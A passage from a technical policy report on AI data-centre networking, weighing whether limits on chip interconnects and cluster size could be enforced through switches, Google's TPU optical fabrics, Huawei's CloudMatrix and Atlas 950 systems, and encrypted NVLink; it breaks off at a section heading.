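Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion in 2025 to let other companies connect their own processors and AI chips to NVLink. Amazon, for example, plans to support it in its Trainium4 chip. Buyers can then choose a different AI chip but still need Nvidia's switches. If many chip designers joined, a peer cap in NVLink switches would cover more than Nvidia's GPUs, and Nvidia would have more power over who may connect. But a strict cap would give those designers a reason to choose UALink or Ethernet instead.

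### Switch makers as a control point

One argument for regulating switches through their makers is that few companies design the chips. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco are all American, so one government could set conditions for most of the advanced supply. They also share a foundry, which could help confirm how many chips each designer receives. Lightwave reports that Dell'Oro expects shortages to hold back the market for at least another year or two, so buyers who refused the conditions might wait a long time for an alternative. But Dell'Oro also observes that shortages lead operators to buy from more suppliers.

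Designers could add some controls without new hardware. Cisco says it can add features to its programmable chips after sale, and a filter with signed settings might be one of them. But the chip would need a protected place for the verifier's key, or the operator could install different software and remove the filter. This is a practical concern with SONiC, because anyone can change its source code. The chip would have to reject unapproved software, which would take away the freedom that led cloud companies to adopt open systems.

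Switches also have many uses besides training. Cisco sells the same models for connecting GPUs, for storage and for ordinary data-centre traffic. The US Commerce Department has so far declined to treat switches as computers under its AI chip controls. Their other uses have become a somewhat weaker objection to controlling them, since spending on switches for AI back-end networks exceeded spending on switches for ordinary front-end networks for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. A rule could apply only to the fastest models, but its threshold would have to be based on the chip's total capacity rather than port speed, because an operator can divide one 800 Gb/s port into several slower ones or use more network planes.

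Any new rule would leave out existing equipment. Data centres spend about $10 billion a quarter on Ethernet switches, enough to buy 150,000 units at the price AMD gives for a top-end model. Switches can also outlast the GPUs they connect. IEEE ComSoc's *Cisco’s Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric* (2026) describes this as an aim of Cisco's design, which lets operators add new ways of directing traffic without replacing hardware. Old AI chips become less useful to an evader as models grow, but an old switch can still connect new chips, though at a lower speed.

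Chinese suppliers would not need to match Broadcom's best chips either. A switch chip with 25.6 Tb/s, a quarter of the current maximum, has 128 ports of 200 Gb/s. Two tiers of switches with this chip could connect 8,192 GPUs, using 192 switches instead of the 48 needed with the fastest chips. The operator would need more space, power and cables, but the GPUs would have the same bandwidth. AI chips are harder to replace with slower ones, because a cluster of slower chips needs more memory, electricity and communication for the same work. If a government can set conditions for only one component, the AI chip is the better choice.

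Switch makers could still provide useful records. The 1,024-chip hall needs only 32 leaf switches if the operator keeps its 16 pods separate, because the two leaf switches in each pod can connect directly to each other. It needs the 16 spine switches only to join the pods at full speed. A sales register showing 48 switches for that hall would give an inspector a reason to visit. The operator might say the other 16 are storage equipment or spares, and the inspector would have to trace the cables to check.

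## Google's TPU pods and networks without packet switches

A register of packet switches would miss the fastest network in Google's AI clusters. This network, the scale-up fabric, connects up to 9,600 of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (Tensor Processing Units), without separate packet switches. Each TPU has links to a few neighbours and forwards data meant for chips further away.

### How a torus works

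Google arranges most of its training chips in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up. Each chip has four neighbours in a two-dimensional torus and six in a three-dimensional one. A small router inside each chip reads each packet's destination and chooses the next link, so packet switching still takes place, but inside the AI chips.

In each dimension of a torus, the farthest chip is halfway around the ring. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, add these distances to find the longest path between two chips. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest path is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

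The best documented design is from 2020. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, explain how Google built a pod of 4,096 chips:

1. Electrical cables join 64 chips into a cube of 4 × 4 × 4, which fills one rack.
2. Each of the cube's six faces has 4 × 4 = 16 outgoing optical links, so a cube has 96.
3. To close the rings, two links at opposite ends of the same row must lead to the same optical circuit switch. The 96 links form 48 such pairs, so the pod has 48 switches.
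4. Each cube takes up two ports on every switch. A switch has 128 working ports, which is enough for 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips.

Inside the switch, tiny mirrors direct light from one fibre into another and can change position within milliseconds. A job can use any free cubes in the pod, as long as they form a block, which Google calls a slice.

Pods of the current training chip, TPU 8t, keep the three-dimensional torus but have 9,600 chips, slightly more than the 9,216 that Wccftech gives for the previous generation, Ironwood. Green, Yuki and Thottethodi (2026) say in *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* that 8t also keeps the 64-chip cube, so a full pod would have 150 cubes. ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) counts 300 racks, or two per cube. In the TPU v4 layout, 150 cubes would need switches with 300 working ports, so Google must now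 use larger switches or arrange them differently.

Each 8t chip has 19.2 Tb/s of scale-up bandwidth, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. If this figure counts both directions, the chip can send 1.2 TB/s, or 200 GB/s to each of its six neighbours.

Google does use packet switches between pods. Its Virgo network connects more than 134,000 TPUs through two layers of these switches, at 400 Gb/s per chip. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* puts the largest possible training cluster at a million chips.

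### What an optical circuit switch can enforce

An optical circuit switch can limit which cubes connect directly. If the mirrors provide no path between two cubes, no light passes between them, whatever software the chips run. Jouppi and colleagues compare the separation between customers' slices to an air gap. A full TPU v4 pod has only 48 × 64 = 3,072 optical circuits, so the settings are easy to list.

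The switch can't read what a circuit carries, because it never converts the light into data. It can't check the identity of the chip at the other end, count bytes or slow a connection down. It can only leave fewer circuits open, which is a very coarse control. A single 8t link carries 1,600 times the 1 Gb/s that Lucid would allow a whole rack.

A controller could also limit a link's average bandwidth by opening its circuit only briefly. To average 1 Gb/s, one 8t link would have to be open for just over two seconds an hour. The mirrors can switch fast enough, but TPU v4 keeps the same topology for the whole of a training job, so the chips' software would have to handle links that disconnect.

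The switches also cannot divide a cube, because the cables inside it are electrical and fixed. In a sample from November 2022, 29% of the slices in use were smaller than a cube, so something other than the switches had to keep the jobs on those slices apart.

A designer can make a pod larger than the number of ports on each switch seems to allow. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RailX*, propose connecting the rows of a grid to one set of optical switches and the columns to another. With 128-port switches, their layout can join 64 × 64 = 4,096 building blocks, compared with 64 in the TPU v4 layout.

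Even a perfect limit in the optical switches would leave the Virgo network unrestricted. Google now lets TPUs send data from their memory to the network cards without going through the server's processor. The racks also connect to a third network for storage and other services, so a verifier would have to cover all three networks.

### Who makes and controls the switches

Google developed the optical switches in TPU v4 itself, under the name Palomar. Other companies, including Lumentum, Coherent and Huber+Suhner, sell optical circuit switches. These switches work with light from many kinds of equipment, so a buyer depends less on one supplier than with NVLink switches.

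Tom's Hardware reports that Google also designs the TPUs, with Broadcom and MediaTek as partners, and that TSMC manufactures them. In its own data centres, Google would therefore be building a limit on itself. But Vahdat (2026) writes in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* that customers can now install TPUs in their own data centres. Google could in principle keep control of the optical switches there and enforce a limit on the customer, but the customer would have physical access to the fibres.

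A torus doesn't need optical switches. Google cabled its previous system, TPU v3, as a fixed two-dimensional torus of 1,024 chips. Nobody could use it until every chip and cable was in place and tested, so a late delivery of any component delayed the whole machine.

Failures are the bigger problem. TPU v4 has one server for every four chips. If each server works 99.9% of the time, all 1,024 servers in a full pod work at once only 36% of the time. A cube has 16 servers, so even if each works only 99% of the time, the whole cube works 85% of the time, and the optical switches can assemble a slice from working cubes. The optical equipment accounts for less than 5% of the system's cost. Without the switches, a technician would have to move fibres by hand after a failure. An evader might accept that, since the switches save time but the network can work without them.

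### Why a cap on neighbours does not cap the cluster

Each TPU 8t has six direct neighbours but can work with 9,599 other chips. Even a cap of two direct neighbours per chip would not limit the size of a cluster, because any number of chips can be connected in a ring. Each chip in the ring has exactly two neighbours, and data can travel around it from any chip to any other.

The chips can also sum their gradients efficiently. In a ring all-reduce, each chip exchanges data only with its two neighbours and sends at most twice the size of the gradients, however many chips the ring contains. Adding chips therefore does not require more neighbours or faster links. A cap on the number of neighbours would limit the cluster's size only if it were set at one, because chips could then connect only in pairs.

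Fewer neighbours do reduce performance when every chip has to send data to every other, as in expert parallelism. If a packet takes h hops on average, it uses capacity on h links, so each chip can send data at no more than 1/h of its total link bandwidth. The average is about n/4 hops in a ring of n chips, and in a torus it is the sum of the averages for each dimension.

The table applies this to 4,096 chips that can each send 1.2 TB/s in total, however many neighbours share it.

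| Network | Neighbours per chip | Longest path | Rounds in an all-reduce | Most that each chip can send in all-to-all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2,048 hops | 8,190 | 1.2 GB/s |
| 64 × 64 torus | 4 | 64 hops | 252 | 38 GB/s |
| 16 × 16 × 16 torus | 6 | 24 hops | 90 | 100 GB/s |

Moving the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.23 seconds in all three networks, plus a short delay for each round. All-to-all traffic is more than 80 times slower in the ring than in the three-dimensional torus. A cap on neighbours would therefore restrict how developers train large mixture-of-experts models, but it would not stop them from pooling chips.

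Even the three-dimensional torus handles this kind of traffic poorly. If Google arranges the 9,600 chips of an 8t pod as 20 × 20 × 24, the average path is 16 hops, and each chip can send at most 75 GB/s to the pod as a whole. That is only 1.5 times the 50 GB/s of its connection to Virgo. Developers can avoid most of the loss by keeping a model's experts close together. Within a single cube with closed rings, the average path is three hops, so each chip can use a third of its bandwidth.

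Rewiring the network can also raise its throughput. Google can twist the torus by connecting some rows to different rows at the edges, which shortens the longest paths. Jouppi and colleagues measured 1.63 times the all-to-all throughput of an ordinary torus on 128 chips and 1.31 times on 256. Green and colleagues used an optimisation program to find less regular layouts that Google's existing cubes and optical switches could form. In simulation, these handled all-to-all traffic 1.6 times as fast as the best torus. Both kinds of rewiring left each chip with the same number of neighbours, so that number is a poor guide to a network's performance as well as to its size.

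### What a sound rule has to count

A rule that is meant to limit the size of a cluster has to count every chip that others can reach at a useful bandwidth, including through intermediate chips. One way to write it is to require the operator to divide the whole installation into groups. Each group S may contain at most n chips, and the links that leave it may carry at most β bytes per second in total:

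$$|S| \le n \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{\text{links leaving } S} \text{bandwidth} \le \beta$$

The ring fails this test for any strict value of β because, if the operator divides it into groups of 64 chips, each group still has two full-speed links to the outside. The test uses the sum of the link speeds because a separate limit on each link would allow an operator to join two groups with many slow links. The sum has to include network cards and storage connections as well as the scale-up fabric.

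A TPU 8t cube also far exceeds Lucid's cap. Its 96 optical links can send 19.2 TB/s and its connections to Virgo another 3.2 TB/s. Together that is about 180,000 times the cap for a rack of similar size.

This definition is more durable because it doesn't depend on the network's layout. Zhu and colleagues observe that designs for large scale-up fabrics have "not converged", and the same chip can be used in different layouts. Google's new TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t but a different network, called Boardfly, according to Infobae's *Google presenta las nuevas TPU 8tx y 8i Max* (2026). A verifier who knew only which chips an operator had bought would therefore not know how they were connected.

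It is harder to say who could measure the links. Google loads a fixed forwarding table into each TPU before a job, and the chip could sign a copy of it, but this would be incomplete evidence because a program can relay data without using the table. The program receives a message, stores it in memory and sends the contents on as a new message, much as each chip does in a ring all-reduce. A table that listed only two neighbours would therefore be compatible with a cluster of any size.

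The optical switches' controller records which cubes are connected, but it belongs to the operator and has no record of fibres that bypass the switches. An inspector would find those fibres by tracing the cables. The inspector would not need to map the whole data centre, because the rule concerns only the links that leave each group. For a cube, that means checking the 96 optical links, the 64 chips' connections to Virgo, and the storage network. The inspector would then have to make sure that nobody added a cable later.

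### Boardfly and Amazon's return to switches

Google designed the Boardfly network for its inference chip, TPU 8i, to shorten the paths in all-to-all traffic. Four chips form a board, eight boards cabled directly to one another form a group, and optical circuit switches connect 36 groups, for a total of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. The longest path is seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of the same size, and Google claims up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy work. The tradeoff is a smaller pod, with about a ninth as many active chips as a TPU 8t pod.

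Amazon has responded to the same problem by going back to switches. Its Trainium2 chips formed a torus, with 16 chips in a server and 64 in the largest scale-up domain. A torus of 4 × 4 × 4 chips has an average path of three hops, so all-to-all traffic can use at most a third of the link bandwidth. For Trainium3, Amazon introduced its own switch chip, NeuronSwitch, and enlarged the domain to 144 chips.

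Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will extend the domain to as many as 1,152 chips and double the bandwidth between them, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). HeadTopics' *Amazon Unveils Trainium4 and Trainium3SR to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips* reports that Amazon will connect the chips with UALink and Nvidia's NVLink Fusion. Companies normally use both with switches, so Amazon is unlikely to return to a pure torus.

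Amazon, like Google, is becoming a supplier to other operators. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that it will start selling Trainium3 chips to outside buyers in 2027. A limit that Amazon could enforce as a cloud provider would then have to work on equipment that its buyers own.

### Rail-only networks and RailX

Operators of Nvidia GPUs can also do without many switches. In a rail-optimised network, the first GPU of every server connects to one set of switches, called a rail, the second GPU to another, and so on. Further switches normally connect the rails, but a rail-only network omits them. Data bound for a GPU on another rail first crosses the server's NVLink fabric to a GPU on that rail. DeepSeek's eight separate InfiniBand networks worked in a similar way.

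The loss on all-to-all traffic is modest because NVLink is much faster than the network cards. In a Vera Rubin rack, it has 7.5 times their bandwidth, so the extra step adds about 13% to the transfer time if the steps don't overlap. With one 512-port switch per rail, 72 switches could connect 36,864 GPUs in 512 racks at 200 Gb/s per GPU. An ordinary two-tier network would need about 216 of these switches. Rail-only networks still depend on packet switches, but an evader would have to obtain only a third as many.

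RailX replaces all the packet switches between servers with optical circuit switches. Each node is a small grid of chips with very fast direct links, and the optical switches join the nodes along rows and columns. With 25 chips per node and 128-port switches, RailX could connect 102,400 chips. Feng and colleagues estimate that a network for 200,000 chips would cost $1.3 billion, or $6,500 per chip, and that all-to-all bandwidth would cost less than half as much as with packet switches.

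RailX can form a torus or denser layouts in which any node can reach any other in two hops. By the paper's formulas, all-to-all traffic can use about 1/32 of the bandwidth between nodes in a torus of 64 × 64 nodes, and half of it in the best layout, which requires each node to have enough ports to reach all the others in its row and column. RailX is a proposed design, and it requires AI chips with built-in routers.

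### Could an operator do this with Nvidia GPUs?

Nvidia controls the NVLink protocol and firmware, so an operator could hardly build a large NVLink torus without the company's help. Nvidia once connected GPUs directly. According to Duan and colleagues, the first generation of NVLink joined eight GPUs in a "cube-mesh", in which some pairs had no direct link. Nvidia later added switches.

Connecting servers through their network cards is much easier, because an ordinary cable can join two cards directly. Suppose each server has eight GPUs and eight 400 Gb/s cards. In a group of eight servers, each could use seven cards to connect to the other seven servers and the last card to connect to a neighbouring group. A mixture-of-experts model with its experts spread over the group, as in DeepSeek's training run, would have seven eighths of the bandwidth that a switched network provides. The groups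 could form a ring of any length. Summing the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model across 1,000 servers would take about 1.4 seconds, twice as long as with switches.

This is even simpler with current racks. The cards in a Vera Rubin rack provide 200 GB/s per GPU, enough for two 800 Gb/s ports, so a rack has 144 ports. The operator could therefore connect 145 racks, with 10,440 GPUs, by running a cable directly from each rack to every other. Summing the same model's gradients across racks would take about 0.02 seconds, the same as in a switched network.

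These figures are calculated, and a working cluster would be less convenient. Each pair of racks would share one 100 GB/s cable, so a job that used only a few racks would run slowly unless other racks forwarded some of its data. A failed rack would be harder to replace, and the operator would have to write software to relay data inside each rack. DeepSeek wrote its own communication software for a similar purpose, so a capable team could probably do this. Network cards and 10,440 cables would connect the racks, so an inspector would find no packet switches between them.

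## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Unlike Google, which joins its chips without separate packet switches, Huawei built CloudMatrix 384 with more switch chips than AI chips. The switches run Unified Bus (UB), Huawei's own scale-up fabric, and join 384 AI chips into one scale-up domain, more than five times as many as in Nvidia's current rack. The fabric doesn't use NVLink, and a limit imposed through Western switch makers would not cover systems like this one.

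### Two levels of Unified Bus switches

The AI chip is the Ascend 910C, designed by Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei builds the system. Each chip is a package with two compute dies and eight stacks of memory. Eight chips and four of Huawei's Kunpeng CPUs form a node. The 48 nodes have 192 CPUs in total and fill 12 racks. Four more racks hold only switches.

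Data travels from one node to another in three stages:

1. Each die has seven links into the fabric, and each node has seven first-level switch chips to receive them.
2. Each first-level chip has 16 links to the switch racks, one to each of the 16 second-level chips in its own sub-plane. There are seven sub-planes, one for each first-level chip in a node.
3. Each second-level chip has 48 ports, one for every node, and sends the data down to the right one.

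This adds up to 336 first-level and 112 second-level switch chips, or 448 in total, compared with 36 in a Vera Rubin rack. The 48 ports also limit the system to 48 nodes.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists 784 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth for the 910C. This figure probably counts both directions, since *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly 400 GB/s. That would be 392 GB/s in each direction, or 28 GB/s for each of a chip's 14 links. As in Nvidia's rack, a peer cap in the switches would have to cover every path, because leaving one of the seven sub-planes uncapped would give each chip 56 GB/s.

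### The two slower networks

CloudMatrix also has a scale-out fabric, which uses remote direct memory access over Ethernet. Only the AI chips connect to it. SemiAnalysis (2025) put the fabric's speed at 400 Gb/s per chip, about an eighth of UB's. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Huawei's xDeepServe team, 2025) explains that the fabric can join several CloudMatrix systems and include servers with the older 910B chip.

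The third network connects to the rest of the data centre and carries storage, management and user traffic. Each node reaches it through one DPU, which Huawei calls the Qingtian card, so eight AI chips share a single connection. Zuo and colleagues compared this network with UB by storing the intermediate results of earlier conversations in CPU memory and having the AI chips fetch them over each network. The system processed prompts up to 1.52 times as fast when the data came over UB.

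Huawei's engineers would like to merge the two slower networks. They argue that traffic from tensor and expert parallelism mostly stays inside one system, and that an ordinary data-centre network can carry the remaining traffic. If they are right, a cap on the links between systems would have to be well below ordinary data-centre speeds to slow training much.

The Qingtian card also runs the software that configures the UB and scale-out links. In its own cloud, Huawei therefore both makes the part that would enforce a limit and controls its settings.

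### Compared with Nvidia's racks

The table compares CloudMatrix with Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack and its current one. The figures come from the manufacturers or are calculated from their per-chip figures, except for power, which SemiAnalysis estimated.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip packages | 384 | 72 | 72 |
| Compute dies | 768 | 144 | 144 |
| Peak 16-bit computing power (PFLOPS) | up to 300 | 180 | about 290 |
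| Memory on the AI chips | 49 TB | 13.5 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Total memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 576 TB/s | up to 1,580 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip, one direction | 392 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s (1,800 as first announced) |
| Power | about 560 kW | about 145 kW | – |

One PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second. Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) gave the figure of 300 PFLOPS in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* without stating the precision. The efficiency figures of Zuo and colleagues imply that each chip performs about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the chip is half as fast at 16 bits, the system reaches about 290 PFLOPS, close to Xu's figure.

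Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. A 910C has less than a third of the computing power of a GPU in the GB200 rack and about a fifth of that of a Rubin GPU. Its links are also slower, but it has more scale-up bandwidth relative to its computing power than either Nvidia GPU, so the fabric is fast enough for the chips.

This approach uses more power and requires optical links. SemiAnalysis estimates that CloudMatrix uses almost four times as much power as the GB200 rack for 1.7 times the computing power, or about 2.3 times as much energy per operation. It also argued that electricity is less of a constraint in China than in Western countries, which makes the higher power use easier for Huawei to accept. Xu says that copper cables can connect two cabinets at most, so a system of 16 racks needs optical links. SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 optical modules in CloudMatrix, whereas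 Nvidia's NVLink racks use copper.

A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack now roughly matches a CloudMatrix in computing power, but Huawei's larger domain still has an advantage in memory. Kimi K3's training state, about 45 TB, is too large for a Rubin rack but just fits in a CloudMatrix, with little room left for working memory. A cap on outside bandwidth would not limit a training run inside one system, but the run would be slow. A CloudMatrix running at the same share of its peak as DeepSeek's H800s would need about a year to repeat the main training stage of DeepSeek-V3.

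### Measured communication and serving speed

Zuo and colleagues report that communication between nodes is almost as fast as within one, with bandwidth less than 3% lower and delay less than a microsecond longer. A year later, Hu and colleagues, who include Huawei engineers, found a larger difference. Bandwidth was 12% lower between nodes than within one (150 GB/s compared with 170 GB/s), and the delay rose from 0.7 to 2.1 microseconds. The two groups may have measured different things, but the later figures suggest that software still has to account for whether data travels within a node or between nodes.

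Even so, the fabric performs well on the traffic that gave DeepSeek the most trouble. With a model's experts spread over 256 dies, CloudMatrix sent tokens to the experts in 152 microseconds and collected the results in 149. DeepSeek's software took 194 and 360 microseconds, respectively, on 256 H800s communicating over InfiniBand.

To test serving, Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the 384 chips. They used 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers, with one expert on each of the 160 chips' 320 dies. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second. DeepSeek reports an average of 1,850 per H800 in regular service and 2,325 in a test closer to ideal conditions. Huawei's result assumes that 70% of the tokens the system guesses in advance are correct. The xDeepServe team later reported a peak of 2,400 tokens per second per chip, so a 910C can roughly match an H800 at this task.

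*StrataCL* provides evidence about training. It is a communication library that Hu and colleagues wrote to replace Huawei's standard one, and it changes four things:

- **Memory:** Chips can read each other's memory only after the software has set up access to it. StrataCL does this in the background as soon as a program reserves the memory, usually seconds before any other chip needs it.
- **Small messages:** Instead of passing data around a ring, each chip exchanges data directly with all the others. This was up to 4.5 times as fast for messages of 64 kilobytes, though the ring was better above about 16 megabytes.
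- **Uneven paths:** The library divides transfers among a chip's cores according to how long each path takes, so that fewer cores sit idle waiting for the slowest.
- **Copying:** A separate copying engine moves the data. Otherwise, half of a die's 48 vector cores would have to work on communication to reach 95% of the peak bandwidth. The copying engine is about 9% slower but frees almost all of that core time for the model.

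Hu and colleagues tested the library by training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2 on 256 chips. Training steps were up to 1.4 times as fast as with Huawei's standard library, and in a separate test of a smaller model, the system served 1.9 times as many requests. The training run used tensor parallelism across four dies, a technique DeepSeek had avoided on its H800s.

These gains are relative to Huawei's earlier software on the same hardware, so they don't show how CloudMatrix compares with Nvidia's racks for training. All the speed measurements come from Huawei and its partners.

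### Who makes the parts

Huawei designed most of the system, but it did not make all of the parts in China. The table lists the main components of one CloudMatrix.

| Part | Number | Designer | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 768 | HiSilicon | TSMC for much of the stock, SMIC in China |
| Memory stacks | 3,072 | Samsung and SK Hynix, at least in part | the same companies |
| UB switch chips | 448 | presumably Huawei | unclear |
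| Optical modules | 6,912 | unclear | unclear |

The information on dies and memory comes from outside analysts. US rules have restricted TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, but SemiAnalysis concluded that Huawei obtained a large stock of TSMC dies through another company. It also concluded that most of the memory came from Samsung, and that Huawei stockpiled it before the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. The research firm TechInsights took apart several 910Cs in 2025 and found TSMC dies, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Stockpiles can't support growth for long.

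It is less clear who manufactures Huawei's interconnect chips and where the lasers in its optical modules come from. Xu said in 2025 that Huawei had redesigned both the chips and the modules for the next generation, which suggests that it designs them itself. Switch chips may be easier to replace than AI chips, because they don't need high-bandwidth memory. But if Huawei makes both in the same Chinese factories, the 448 switch chips in each system would use production capacity that could otherwise go to AI chips.

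Huawei also sells Ethernet switches for connecting AI systems to each other. In March 2026, it announced a model with 128 ports of 400 Gb/s (Huawei, 2026). By the formula for a two-level network, 192 of these switches could connect 8,192 chips at the speed of CloudMatrix's scale-out fabric, enough for 21 full systems. Huawei also designs switch chips, but it's unclear from the announcement whether Huawei designed the one in this model.

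Huawei wants to replace the foreign memory in its next generation of chips. Xu announced two types of Huawei high-bandwidth memory for the Ascend 950 chips, one cheaper and one faster. It is unclear who manufactures them and in what quantity.

Xu also said that mainland China would remain behind in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time" and that Huawei could rely only on processes it could obtain. He presented large systems of many chips as the response. Export controls on manufacturing therefore seem to have pushed Huawei towards larger scale-up domains, the opposite of what a limit on domain size would be meant to achieve.

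### Atlas 950 and the size that Huawei has delivered

Huawei calls its large systems SuperPoDs, and CloudMatrix 384 is a cloud version of one named Atlas 900 A3. In September 2025, Xu announced its successor, Atlas 950, and promised it for the fourth quarter of 2026. In its largest form it would have 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 128 compute cabinets, plus 32 cabinets of switches, with optical links throughout. Each chip has 144 GB of memory and 2 TB/s of interconnect bandwidth, 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C.

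Xu compared Huawei's system with the Nvidia rack then called NVL144 and said that Huawei's would have 56.8 times as many processors. That figure counts dies for Nvidia but packages for Huawei. If packages are counted for both, the ratio is 114. Xu said Huawei's system would have only 6.7 times as much computing power, which is a better measure of what the extra chips achieve.

The largest version would weaken caps that treat one scale-up domain as a pod even more than Nvidia's planned eight-rack domain would. With about 1,180 TB of memory, it could hold the full training state of Lucid Computing's 60-trillion-parameter example model, even at 16 bytes per parameter (960 TB).

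Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*, reported that Huawei would display Atlas 950 publicly for the first time in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the system on display had 1,024 AI chips, an eighth of the Atlas 950's maximum, and Huawei's website did not list the full-size version.

| | 1,024 chips | 8,192 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Status | shown in July 2026 | announced, no confirmed delivery |
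| Memory | 147 TB | 1,180 TB |
| Largest training state at 16 bytes per parameter | 9 trillion parameters | 74 trillion parameters |
| Time to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training stage | about seven months | about four weeks |

The times in the last row assume the same share of peak 8-bit speed as DeepSeek achieved on its H800s.

It is also unclear how many systems Huawei has delivered. In September 2026, Huawei said Atlas 950 was in large-scale commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that a cloud service based on the chips would start in China on 30 September and in other countries on 30 November. But ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in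 mid-November. The project cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) and serves foreign customers. Earlier commercial systems may have used the 950PR, a version of the chip for processing prompts that Huawei had planned to release at the start of the year. By late 2026, the 950DT, the training version, was in operation, but probably not in a domain of 8,192 chips.

The older system is more common. Huawei said it had deployed more than 300 by September 2025. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that a year later the company put the total at more than 1,000. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) gives the 1,000 figure for the Atlas 950 instead, which is unlikely because the 950DT arrived so recently. If all 1,000 were full-size, they would contain 384,000 AI chips. Nvidia says it makes more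 than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, each with about as much computing power as one CloudMatrix, so it produces in a month roughly the computing power Huawei had deployed in a year and a half.

Huawei has also changed its plans for the generation after that. In 2025, Xu announced an Atlas 960 with up to 15,488 chips for late 2027. NDTV Profit reports that the version presented in September 2026 can connect up to 4,000 processors, using near-packaged optics, which place the optical parts close to the chip but outside its package. The domain may therefore be smaller than Huawei first planned. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that the training chip for this system, the 960DT, should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

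### The published protocol and UB-Mesh

Huawei began research on UB in 2019 and published the specification of version 2.0 at an event in September 2025. Huawei (2025) also presented its SuperPoD architecture there as open to other companies. A published specification makes it easier for other Chinese chip designers to build compatible processors or switches, so companies other than Huawei might also become able to put a limit into a UB network. They would still need a factory to make the chips, and publication alone doesn't show that anyone else has built a product.

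Zuo and colleagues call the CloudMatrix fabric a precursor to UB-Mesh, a Huawei design that would need fewer switches. Liao and colleagues described it in *UB-Mesh* (2025). Its basic pattern is a full mesh in several dimensions. In a grid of 8 × 8 chips, for example, each chip has a direct link to the seven others in its row and the seven others in its column, and it can reach any of the remaining 49 in two hops. With m chips along each of n dimensions, the numbers are

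$$\text{links per chip} = n(m-1), \qquad \text{longest path} = n \text{ hops}$$

A torus of the same 64 chips would need only four links per chip, but its longest path would be eight hops. The full mesh uses more links to shorten the path, and most of those links can be short copper cables inside a cabinet. Switches are then needed only to connect larger groups.

Atlas 950 partly fits this pattern. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* gives 64 AI chips per cabinet, the number in an 8 × 8 grid. But Atlas 950 has one cabinet of switches for every four cabinets of AI chips, so it still uses many switches. If later systems rely more on direct links, an inspector would have fewer switches but many more cables to check.

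### What Western rules still reach

A limit built into switches from Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco or Marvell would not affect the scale-up fabric of CloudMatrix or Atlas 950, because Huawei controls the protocol and presumably the switch chips. US officials therefore could not limit that fabric by setting conditions for those companies.

The gap also extends outside China. Huawei is offering Atlas 950 in Europe, according to Techzine, and foreign customers can rent its chips through the cloud. An operator that wanted to avoid a limit in Western switches could in principle move to Huawei's equipment. It would have to adapt its software, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls.

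Supply is the stronger constraint for now. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not produce enough to meet demand within China. Controls on advanced chip manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory affect every system it builds, whatever network joins the chips. They especially affect a design that uses more than five times as many AI chips as Nvidia's for the same computing power. They restrict how many systems Huawei can make, but they don't stop a buyer from joining the finished ones into a large cluster.

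A limit on connections would need Huawei's cooperation or an order from the Chinese government. It would be technically easier to introduce in the CloudMatrix 384 than in a cluster with parts from several suppliers, because Huawei designs the AI chip, the fabric and the DPU that configures it. A foreign verifier would still need a way to check that Huawei had built the limit as agreed.

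## Encrypted NVLink in Vera Rubin as a check on permitted peers

On an ordinary NVLink rack, the operator can use a few commands to change which GPUs may communicate. Encryption could make a peer cap harder to undo, because two chips without a shared key can't exchange usable data even if a cable and a route connect them. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack can already encrypt NVLink between all 72 GPUs. For now, this feature protects customers from whoever hosts their hardware, and customers choose whether to use it.

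### How two chips set up a protected link

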